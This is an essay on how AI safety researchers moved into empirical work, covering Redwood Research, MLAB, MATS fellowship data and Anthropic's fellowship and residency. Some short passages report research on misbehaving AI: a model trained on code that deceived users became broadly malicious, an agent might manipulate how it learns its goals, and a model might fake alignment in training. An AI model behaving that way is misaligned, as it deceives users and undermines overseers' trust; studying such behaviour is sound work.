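Shlegeris has a computer science degree and attended a coding bootcamp at 19. In late 2019, he wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he was spending only about half his time on technical work. MIRI's fundraising post from the following month listed him as the contact for its workshops for computer scientists, so he was recruiting as well as doing research.

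In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded with Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalls that MIRI had more or less given up on the big project he had been working on. He and several others had by then moved on to something else, which they dropped in mid-2021 to start empirical safety research. This effort became Redwood Research, which had ten staff by that October and Christiano on its board.

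For their first project, they tried to stop a language model from ever continuing fan fiction with a passage in which somebody got hurt. They trained a second model, called a classifier, to block violent continuations. Contractors then searched for violent text that the classifier failed to block, and the researchers retrained it on those examples. The task was a stand-in for ensuring that a future system never takes some catastrophic action.

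The classifier was somewhat harder to fool than one trained by simpler methods, but it was far from perfect. Redwood's first write-up overstated the result, and the researchers published a correction after complaints. Shlegeris blames the overstatement partly on pressure to look competent while competing with Anthropic for hires. He also learned from a researcher at Anthropic that the paper had not had much influence on the company's later work on similar classifiers.

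Few of the mistakes Shlegeris describes concern programming. He thinks the team should have expected its first machine learning paper to be poor and picked a project of about a month, so that they would lose little time if it failed. When Redwood later moved into interpretability, he chose the subject partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now thinks that skill is of minor importance in interpretability, and wishes the team had started with the simplest informative experiments that nobody had tried. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined Redwood around December 2021, says the team made many of its mistakes in this period because they were not yet very good researchers.

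Two colleagues gave this account from memory several years later, and others at Redwood might tell it differently. But the mistakes are plausible for someone coming from theory, where one ambitious idea can justify years of work. An experimenter often learns more from a quick test that might fail. If other theorists who switched to experiments had the same trouble, retraining took much longer than learning the software.

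### Redwood's bootcamp

Redwood also tried to teach machine learning to other people interested in alignment. In January 2022, it ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a three-week course in Berkeley, with Lightcone Infrastructure. The first call for applications, Redwood Research's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, invited students, young professionals and people who already had a track record in alignment or effective altruism but wanted to brush up on machine learning.

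The participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, five or six days a week. The organisers wanted strong programmers who knew roughly a year of university applied mathematics. They outlined the course in Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*:

| Stage | Main exercises |
|---|---|
| Before arrival | Array programming in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library |
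| Week 1 | Building an image-recognition network from scratch, then a small copy of PyTorch itself, including the method that works out how to adjust each parameter |
| Week 2 | Building the language models BERT and GPT-2, training them further on chosen text, and examining their internals |
| Week 3 | Splitting a model across several processors, reinforcement learning (including on language models), and more interpretability |
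| Week 4 (optional) | Participants' own projects, and question sessions with alignment researchers |

Some participants were surprised by how little of the curriculum was about alignment. Shlegeris, who designed it with Ned Ruggeri of App Academy, thought alignment experiments required basically the same skills as understanding machine learning systems in general, so participants could learn those skills first and apply them to alignment afterwards.

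The first course had 28 participants, according to an announcement Redwood published a few months later. In the podcast, Shlegeris recalls about 40, but he may be thinking of the second course, in August 2022, which was planned for 40.

Nobody seems to have published how many participants were veterans. About two thirds of the first group were students who couldn't take a job straight away. A student could have done alignment research before mid-2020, but most veterans would have been in the remaining third, which was nine or ten people. That third also included young professionals with no alignment experience, so the number of veterans was probably lower. Redwood expected half the participants in the second course to be students, so at most about 20 of the others could have been veterans.

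One veteran who took part was Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. She had worked on debate experiments at OpenAI before GPT-3, so she was improving her skills rather than switching from theory. By contrast, Shlegeris remembers a young quantitative trader who arrived saying he was very unlikely to go into safety. When Shlegeris ran into him a few years later, he was working on safety at an AI company.

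Shlegeris says about 70% of MLAB's purpose was to help people already interested in safety get jobs in the field and do them well. Redwood Research hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first course. Shlegeris thinks a majority of MLAB's participants may now work on AI safety, though many of them would have done so anyway. After the second course, Redwood said it had no plans for another, but ARENA, a later training programme, reused parts of the curriculum. MLAB was therefore an organised retraining programme, but probably mostly for newcomers.

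### Owain Evans

Owain Evans, who now runs experiments on language models, has a doctorate in philosophy but had worked in machine learning for years before GPT-3. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Evans, 2020), one of his two doctoral supervisors at MIT worked on machine learning, and he was a research assistant in a computing group there before he graduated in 2015. He then joined the Future of Humanity Institute, and by 2020 he described himself as a research scientist in machine learning.

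Evans's main subject was preference learning, in which a program tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. This is hard because people make mistakes. Someone who walks to a closed restaurant may not know it's closed, and someone who eats a doughnut may have meant to keep to a diet. Evans and two colleagues built a model that allowed for false beliefs and for preferences that change over time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, they then surveyed hundreds of people online, whose judgements about such cases were similar to the model's inferences. In 2017 he also co-wrote a paper on having a person step in to block an agent's dangerous actions while it learns.

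After GPT-3 appeared, Owain Evans began experimenting on language models. An early project, listed on his website, tested how truthful GPT-3 was. It used questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they were better at imitating human mistakes.

Owain Evans now directs TruthfulAI, a nonprofit that studies the psychology of language models, and is best known for work on emergent misalignment. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he explains that his team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then sometimes misbehaved in ways unrelated to code, such as giving malicious advice or praising Nazis.

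His team ran two comparisons to find the cause. When they removed the security flaws from the training examples, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to study in a computer security class. So the flaws alone weren't enough, and the assistant's deception of the user seems to have mattered. In a small survey before publication, people who hadn't seen the result failed to predict it.

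Evans had to learn how language models behave, but he already knew how to design an experiment and compare a model's answers with people's. He is better described as a continuing veteran who changed his subject than as a convert to experiments. Someone who gave more weight to his philosophy degree or his more conceptual early papers could reasonably disagree.

### Leike and Christiano switched too early

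Jan Leike moved from theory to experiments several years before GPT-3. His doctoral thesis, finished in 2016, was about idealised reinforcement learning agents, some of which would need unlimited computing power. He then joined DeepMind, and in 2017 he, Christiano and others published an influential experiment on human feedback, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short video clips.

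Leike kept doing some theory for a time after he turned to experiments. MIRI's 2020 update mentions a paper he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and others on how an agent could manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. But he was already an established experimenter by mid-2020, so his later jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic don't mark a switch from theory to experiments.

Christiano fits even less well, because he returned mainly to theory after GPT-3. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he did this work.

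Without the mid-2020 cut-off, Hubinger, Shlegeris, Evans, Leike and Christiano could all be counted as converts. The cut-off removes Leike and Christiano, and Evans is doubtful, so only Hubinger and Shlegeris are clear cases.

### Joe Carlsmith

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025. He had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019, on a team, which he eventually led, that investigated the beliefs behind the funder's priorities. The team once summed up the hypotheses it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). His own reports covered how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, whether AI systems would seek power, and whether they might pretend to be aligned during training.

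His job at Anthropic is to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. He was a veteran who had worked on strategy, and he now works on actual models because Anthropic uses the constitution in training. But deciding what a model should value is different from running experiments on it, so a count of veterans who turned to experiments would probably include him only if it went by employer rather than daily work.

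### The researchers who stayed with theory

Several of MIRI's best-known theorists never turned to experiments. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant was working on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent without first assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, was developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. Abram Demski was writing about probability and decision theory.

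MIRI itself moved away from research. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dates the start of its research cutbacks to late 2020 and 2021, and its turn to public awareness and governance research to 2023. In a strategy post that January, MIRI (2024) had said policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress in time, and ChatGPT had made the public and politicians more willing to listen. Someone at MIRI argued in a dissenting note that it should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers.

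The theorists lost their jobs because of the change. MIRI (2024) wrote in its June newsletter that it had considered giving the Agent Foundations team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but had decided to part ways. The team left at the end of that month. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly. A separate attempt to fund several former MIRI researchers together raised only small sums, according to a comment under the newsletter.

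Demski and his colleagues carried on with theory at this point, even though AI companies were hiring for experimental work and they had a financial reason to retrain. Critics such as Wentworth say that funding pushes people towards tractable experiments, which may well be true of newcomers but wasn't true of these veterans.

Their position improved in 2026. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni were joining Resolution, a new nonprofit, to continue research in the MIRI tradition. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution has a grant of $108 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and will receive another $52 million if it meets conditions on hiring and computing needs. The money is for the whole organisation, which also runs experiments and is investing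 heavily in automating research. Gillen's team hopes that AI can speed up its theoretical work, though he isn't sure how much it will help.

### How many converts could MIRI have supplied?

MIRI had 21 researchers when GPT-3 appeared, assuming nobody else joined or left between February and July 2020. If all 21 had switched to experiments and stayed in the field, they would make up 3.5% of the 604 technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025.

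Not all of them switched. Garrabrant and Demski stayed with theory, while Yudkowsky and Soares turned mainly to warning the public. If MIRI counted all four in its research team, 17 others may have switched, including Hubinger and Shlegeris. Those 17 would make up just under 3% of the 2025 field. Some of the other 15 were programmers who could have picked up machine learning fairly quickly, but MIRI's updates don't record where they went.

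MIRI's figures also improve on an earlier estimate. McAleese's table gave a pool of only 22 potential converts at MIRI, CORAL and the Future of Humanity Institute, because it used staff numbers from after MIRI's research team had shrunk. Replacing the 12 he lists for MIRI and CORAL with MIRI's 21 researchers raises the pool to about 31, or 5% of the 2025 field.

Theorists elsewhere, including some at CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, would add to this pool. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Alex Turner proved theorems about why AI agents might seek power, and he later ran experiments on language models. Even if these theorists doubled the pool and all of them turned to experiments, they and the 31 would make up only about a tenth of the field.

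MIRI probably brought more people into empirical work by recruiting them than by retraining its own staff. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2019 and planned ten for 2020, and it says the workshops led to hires at MIRI and other safety organisations. Later it helped set up a shared office used by Redwood and others, and often suggested that researchers and engineers who didn't suit MIRI apply to Redwood instead.

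## MATS and other independent fellowships

MIRI's workshops and Redwood's bootcamp were short courses. A late-stage fellowship pays people to do research under a mentor for several months, in the hope that it leads to a job. MATS, the largest independent fellowship, began in late 2021, and 631 people had taken part by the summer of 2026, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. McAleese counted 604 technical researchers in the field a year earlier. If most of the 631 stayed, MATS alone could account for much of the field's growth.

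### From application to extension

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the early cohorts of MATS, which then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. MATS is now an independent charity, and its initials stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

Applicants first pick one or more research tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who get through apply to "streams", each run by a mentor or group of mentors with a research agenda. MATS's *Summer 2026* compares this to applying to doctoral supervisors.

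In 2022 SERI asked each mentor for a set of questions good enough to pick out people they would be happy to supervise. In summer 2026 MATS centralised the early stages for the first time, as it explains in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Language models screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest. For the empirical track, the score was:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

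Technical execution was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Mentors then reviewed the best-scoring applicants and ranked the ones they wanted. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached this last stage, mentors ranked 189, and 126 (5.7%) received offers.

MATS fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks on a project they usually choose with their mentor. Most are in Berkeley and the rest are in London. Some streams pool their mentors. In one, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. Mentors give each fellow at least an hour a week. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help when a project gets stuck.

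In the winter 2027 cohort, MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and technical fellows will get up to $16,000 a month for computing. Fellows can then apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS (2026) estimates that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and that it makes up roughly 60% of all the time people spend in the programme. Most fellows therefore spend closer to a year than a summer doing paid research.

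### Growth by cohort

According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the first cohort, in winter 2021–22, was small, and the second was the first full-scale one. The table combines its figures with those in MATS's *Winter 2023* and *Summer 2025*, the summer 2026 page, and retrospectives on the two cohorts in between. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) wrote the retrospective on summer 2023.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
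|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of fellows roughly quadrupled in four years, while the number of mentors rose fourteenfold. Fellows don't necessarily have a mentor almost to themselves, though, because mentors often supervise projects together and some take on far more people than others. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, has worked with about 60 fellows.

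MATS had plenty of willing mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers offered to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have about 80 places. In summer 2025, 115 researchers applied to mentor and 57 took part. Money was one limit on the program's size, at least in winter 2023–24, when MATS couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. It had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after alumni said they would have come for less, which let it admit about 18 more people. That winter, 74% of mentors also said that mentoring took time from their existing projects.

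In autumn 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year instead of two, so its annual intake can grow even if the cohorts get no bigger.

Applications grew faster than places. MATS had 429 applicants in winter 2023–24 and accepted 15% of them. For summer 2026 it received 2,210 completed applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* These came from the 2,203 applicants given above, seven of whom appear in the data twice. Adding up applications over several years would overstate the number of people trying to enter the field by much more, because many people reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before.

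### Who gets in

MATS reports its fellows' level of education more often than their field of study. Rocket and colleagues report that in summer 2023, 13% of fellows had a PhD and another 10% were working towards one. In the following cohort, 28% had a PhD or were in a doctoral programme, and almost half of all fellows were students of some kind. Most fellows were early in their careers, as were most respondents to AE Studio's survey.

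It is hard to tell whether applicants have become more or less qualified, because MATS's analysis of its applicant pool is inconsistent. In its table, the share whose highest degree is a bachelor's falls from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% in summer 2026, but the written summary describes a rise. The share with doctorates rises from 20% to 28%, then falls to 8% in summer 2026. However, the shares for that cohort add up to only 75%, so a quarter of its applicants are missing from the table, and many of them may well have doctorates. The totals for completed applications don't depend on these percentages and are probably sound.

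Individual fellows had very different backgrounds. Marius Hobbhahn had done a PhD in machine learning and some independent alignment research. Joseph Bloom, now at the UK AI Security Institute, had studied computational biology and statistics. Naci Cankaya has a master's degree in physics, and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi describes himself as having no academic background. MATS chose these people to advertise the programme, so their backgrounds don't show what the average fellow is like.

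MATS explicitly welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Under its scoring formula for summer 2026, they can still get in, but are at a disadvantage. Machine learning engineering directly accounts for only 17.5% of the total score (half of 35%), but MATS also multiplies the research skills score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience is distant from the streams they chose, and by 0.85 if it is adjacent. An applicant with otherwise perfect marks would score 80 instead of 100 if their research had been in a distant field. Wentworth, who would like the field to recruit physicists, has mentored at MATS.

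Applicants who had already been active in AI safety were only slightly more likely to be ranked by mentors. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of safety programme or activity each applicant had taken part in. If one ranked and one unranked applicant were picked at random, the ranked applicant would have the higher count about 52.5% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

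Applicants' views on AI risk mattered more. MATS asked them to put a list of AI risks in order and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. In the same kind of comparison, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 65% of the time. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Much of this gap arose before mentors saw any applications, because low scorers tended to drop out in the early stages. MATS therefore seems to select people who share its outlook, whether or not they have a record in the community. Critics like Wentworth who worry about a closed recruiting pipeline are partly right, because outsiders can get in but have a better chance if they have learned to think about AI risk as insiders do.

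Most fellows also seem to count as safety-motivated. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated their fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% scored at least 6. A score of 5 described someone partly motivated who might change focus if the work became too inconvenient. However, fellows had good reason to want their mentors to see them as committed.

Most fellows now enter empirical research. Of the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026, 107 (85%) had listed the empirical track as an interest, compared with 36 for theory. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 107 may have joined a different one.

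### What alumni did next

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. 49% were working or interning in alignment or in control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned). Another 29% were doing independent alignment research. One respondent was working on making AI more capable, and two more alumni doing such work replied too late to be included in the statistics.

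In total, 78% of respondents were in alignment research, but people who had left the field had less reason to reply. Based on the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere from 36% (78% of the 46% who replied), if none of the alumni who ignored the survey were still in alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

MATS's later figures may be more reliable. In 2024, MATS said it was also looking up where each alumnus worked, since this is usually public. It later reported in a call for applications that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. In its most recent call, it reported 75% for those who graduated before 2026. If these figures come from public information, they should be less affected by response bias. They also cover more kinds of work, including policy and computer security. The drop could mean that newer alumni have had less time to find jobs, or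 that jobs have become harder to get.

Some evidence suggests that jobs were hard to find even earlier. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed 36 fellows who had stayed on after the winter 2023–24 programme. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. But only 6% had joined technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing a PhD. Another 17% had no job by December 2024. Mentors had been more hopeful. They judged that 41% of the fellows they evaluated that winter could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year. The two groups don't match exactly, since fellows who got jobs quickly didn't need an extension.

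People may do independent research while they wait for a job. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and concluded that hiring was so selective that it kept promising candidates out of the field, and that AI automation was raising the standard further.

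MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but the published analysis is too inconsistent to update the earlier results. In its table, between 83% and 100% of respondents in each cohort were at AI safety organisations, while the text gives 50% to 80% or more. The text also lists connections and credentials as the main benefits of the programme, but in the table alumni most often credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people), followed by strengthening their résumé (30) and professional connections (24). In a separate overview, MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond and suggests treating the results as an upper bound.

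We can still use the retention figures to roughly estimate how much of the field has been through MATS. If 75% of the 446 alumni MATS had at the turn of 2026 were in the field, that is about 335 people, or 30% of the 1,100 technical and non-technical workers in McAleese's 2025 count. The real share is probably lower, because MATS may count doctoral students and independent researchers whom McAleese missed. If the field has 3,000 people, which fits 80,000 Hours' guess of a few thousand, MATS alumni make up about 11% of it.

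### Organisations that alumni founded

About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations, and MATS lists more than 30 such projects, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs and Theorem. The founders add to the field's headcount themselves and also create jobs for other people, many of whom will never have done a fellowship.

Apollo and Timaeus both came out of the winter 2022–23 cohort, and Evan Hubinger mentored both founders. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He says founders need to know and trust each other, and at MATS they could watch one another work for months without committing to anything. Jesse Hoogland became interested in how models change as they train during the programme. He helped organise two conferences on the subject, which Timaeus now studies.

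Hobbhahn's explanation is plausible and more specific than most praise of this kind. But he later became a MATS mentor, and his comments appear in its recruiting material. He was already working on alignment when he arrived, so MATS may deserve more credit for Apollo than for his career.

Some alumni founded organisations that don't do empirical research. Thomas Larsen studied under Wentworth in one cohort and under MIRI's Nate Soares in another. He continued his work at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He moved from hard theoretical problems to governance, like Alice in Wentworth's story about the field.

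### Clay's data on nine fellowships

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers movement between fellowships, which MATS's own figures can't show. Clay went through the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni of nine late-stage fellowships and found that 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did another afterwards. In total, 21.5% had done at least one other, so about 13 people must have done one both before and after.

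Some of the nine programmes are for policy researchers and journalists, and the table omits them. It lists five that take technical researchers, some of which also take people in governance.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Earlier fellowship | Later fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
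| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

People who do several fellowships tend to do MATS last and often do ERA first. This may partly reflect money as well as prestige, since a fellow with a MATS extension already has funding for up to a year. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* also offers extensions, of up to six months, and about 70% of its recent fellows took one.

Clay was surprised that over a tenth of alumni did another fellowship, given that these programmes are supposed to lead to jobs. A reader replied that some people might need three months of mentoring to change careers and others six, in which case a second fellowship would not be a sign of failure. But evidence of a difficult job market suggests that at least some of these alumni had no better option.

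The 12.4% also doesn't support Clay's inference that fellowships mostly take people from outside the usual stream. Someone can spend years in a university effective altruism club, or post regularly on LessWrong, without doing a fellowship. Many people also leave short or part-time programmes off their profiles. The figure does show that few people need one late-stage fellowship to get into another.

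Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. That is about three times the 1.4% of respondents who told MATS in 2024 that they worked on capabilities. The figures cover different programmes, and a job outside a safety team isn't necessarily capabilities research. Alumni who worked on capabilities may also have been reluctant to tell MATS, whereas Clay didn't depend on their replies.

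He produced this estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement, rather than a formal definition, to decide who worked in AI safety. He advises readers to treat such results as a guide to direction only. A third of the profiles also come from MATS, which skews the overall averages towards it.

### ARENA, SPAR and AI Safety Camp

People often join MATS after one of three less selective or less demanding programmes. ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches machine learning engineering. SPAR offers part-time research projects with a mentor, which people can do remotely. At AI Safety Camp, participants work on projects in teams.

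| Programme | What participants mainly get | MATS alumni with a direct link to it in Clay's data |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Research experience | 13 (6%) |
| AI Safety Camp | Research experience | 9 (4%) |
| ARENA | Technical skills | 7 (3%) |

SPAR has the most links, but it is also large. It accepted about 300 people in one recent round, around three times as many as MATS, which it can do partly because it pays no stipend. A SPAR participant may therefore be no more likely to go on to MATS than an ARENA participant, but there is too little data to tell.

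People also move between MATS and other programs in both directions. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had gone on to an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp. Another had since learned more machine learning at ARENA and wished they had attended MATS a year later, when they could have got more out of it. Cankaya took the more expected route, researching AI hardware at SPAR and then at MATS before joining MIRI.

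At most 29 of the 218 MATS alumni in the data, or 13%, came from these three programmes, assuming every link ran towards MATS and nobody appeared twice. The proportion may rise, because MATS now advises applicants to join SPAR for research experience and ARENA for technical skills. The figure also understates what the three programmes contribute to the field. People who went straight from ARENA to a job, for example, don't appear in Clay's data unless they also did one of the nine fellowships it covers.

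### What fellows would have done otherwise

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its fellows what they would most likely be doing if MATS didn't exist. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by non-alignment work at a technology company (21%). Another 13% chose independent alignment research with a mentor, and 13% chose taking classes.

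Between 24% and 37% of fellows were already on their way into the field through one of the two kinds of independent research. The exact figure is unclear because fellows could give more than one answer. The 21% headed for technology companies are the best evidence that MATS draws people out of ordinary industry. One of them expected to work as a machine learning research engineer, and another as a software developer. MATS appears to recruit some people who would have worked elsewhere and to speed up the entry of others who would have joined the field anyway.

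These answers come from a small cohort and concern a single winter. An engineer who stayed in industry that winter might have entered alignment a year later. Fellows who had just won a place also had some reason to tell the organisers that it mattered.

Alumni gave a similarly mixed picture in the 2024 survey. Asked about their published work, 78% said it possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. One wrote that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research otherwise, but wasn't sure the change was for the better. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job. One respondent found the experience slightly negative and said it slowed their involvement in the field. 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were committed or had savings. This probably overstates how many would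 have come unpaid, because respondents already knew how the programme had gone.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argues that the program should be compared with a world in which junior researchers apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He thinks organisations in that world would struggle to grow even with more money. He says MATS rejects many skilled researchers and engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who can't find anything better.

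Kidd has an obvious interest in the answer, but his point about rejected applicants matters because it separates the effect of one fellow from the effect of the programme. If one fellow had turned down their place, someone almost as good would have taken it, and the field would have lost very little. Without MATS, there would have been none of those places and none of the introductions that led to Apollo. What fellows say they would have done otherwise is a better guide to the programme's effect, though it leaves out what the mentors would have done with their time.

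If those alternatives hold for the estimated 335 alumni in the field, at least 24% would have been doing alignment research anyway, and MATS brought in at most roughly 255 people who would otherwise have been doing something else at the time. The lasting addition is smaller, because some of them would have arrived later by another route. Clay calls this question of counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" among those his data might help answer, but says he doesn't know how to approach it.

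MATS could better estimate its effect on who enters the field by tracking the applicants it almost accepted. In summer 2026 it waitlisted 63 applicants, all of whom mentors had wanted. Comparing their careers in a few years with those of the 126 who received offers would show how much difference a place made to people of broadly similar ability. With groups this small, chance could easily explain a gap of up to about 15 percentage points. Some waitlisted applicants may also have got in after others declined, and others will reapply or join a different fellowship. If most of the waitlisted applicants enter the field anyway, MATS will have had less influence on who entered it than its alumni believe.

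## Anthropic's fellowship and residency programmes

MATS places its fellows with mentors from many organisations, including Anthropic. Anthropic has also run its own fellowship since 2025. In autumn 2026 it began recruiting professors, founders and senior engineers from other technical fields. Neither of Anthropic's programmes requires machine learning experience, so some entrants are neither machine learning recruits nor veterans.

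### From a pilot to more than 200 fellows

Anthropic announced the Fellows Program as a pilot with 10 to 15 places and an application deadline of 20 January 2025. Over the previous year, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. They thought many capable engineers and researchers wanted to move into safety but didn't know how. The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical people. Fellows would work full-time with an Anthropic mentor for six months, without becoming employees. Anthropic hoped each would finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

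The programme now lasts four months and is much larger. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety.

Anthropic had given higher figures in its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, saying that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. Results didn't necessarily get worse. In another version of the advert, on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, the 80% refers to a single cohort. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and some people turn down offers.

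If 35% of 200 fellows joined Anthropic, that is 70 people, or 42 if only 120 had finished when Anthropic calculated the percentage. McAleese estimated in September 2025 that the company had only 40 full-time technical safety staff. Either that estimate was too low or the fellowship has become one of the company's main sources of safety researchers, and probably both. MATS asked its own fellows what they would otherwise have done, but nobody seems to have asked Anthropic's, so the figures don't show how many researchers the programme added to the field.

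The total of 200 may also include people who don't work on alignment. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks in the January cohort for safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

### Getting in without machine learning experience

Applicants for the 2026 cohorts had to be fluent in Python and already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic couldn't sponsor visas for fellows. It offered fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. MATS pays its fellows less than half as much, though it also covers housing and meals.

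Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or previous machine learning experience. Anthropic says successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and other quantitative fields, but doesn't say how many came from each.

These eligibility rules don't show who gets in. Anthropic listed experience with machine learning research and language models as an advantage, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* says relevant work experience improves applicants' chances. A directory of training programmes, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), repeats an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, compared with 5.7% at MATS in summer 2026. If this second-hand estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic could fill every place with people who already know machine learning.

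### A residency for professors, founders and senior engineers

The Anthropic Residency is for people who have already led ambitious technical work and want to move into AI research full-time. Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior rank at technology companies) to apply by 22 November 2026. Residents can stay for six weeks, three months or six months, and are paid at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a six-week stay would pay roughly $40,000 to $58,000.

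Anthropic's *Resident*, an undated advert for an earlier scheme, also sought people from other fields, but expected them to understand basic deep learning and be able to program it. The new programme gives residents time to learn this after they arrive. According to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), which summarises the British listing, machine learning publications are desirable but not required, although applicants must still take a technical assessment.

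Anthropic gives two reasons for recruiting outside machine learning. The first is that the field is young, and many of its senior researchers, including many at Anthropic, started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. The second is that as models improve, good research depends more on framing an agenda and judging "what is worth doing". Anthropic thinks senior people in quantitative fields often have these skills already and can learn enough about AI to apply them.

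The historical claim is plausible. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, was a theoretical physicist, and Trenton Bricken, whose doctorate is in systems biology, was among the possible mentors for the 2026 fellows. Both changed fields successfully, but a list of Anthropic's staff leaves out physicists who tried machine learning and gave up, so it is weak evidence of a new resident's chances.

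Anthropic's hiring gives some support to the argument about judgement. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of the company's hiring and that its managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgement over technical expertise in a particular field. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. When agents do most of the programming, a resident who codes slowly is at less of a disadvantage than in 2021. The study covers the whole company, however, so its findings may not apply to safety research.

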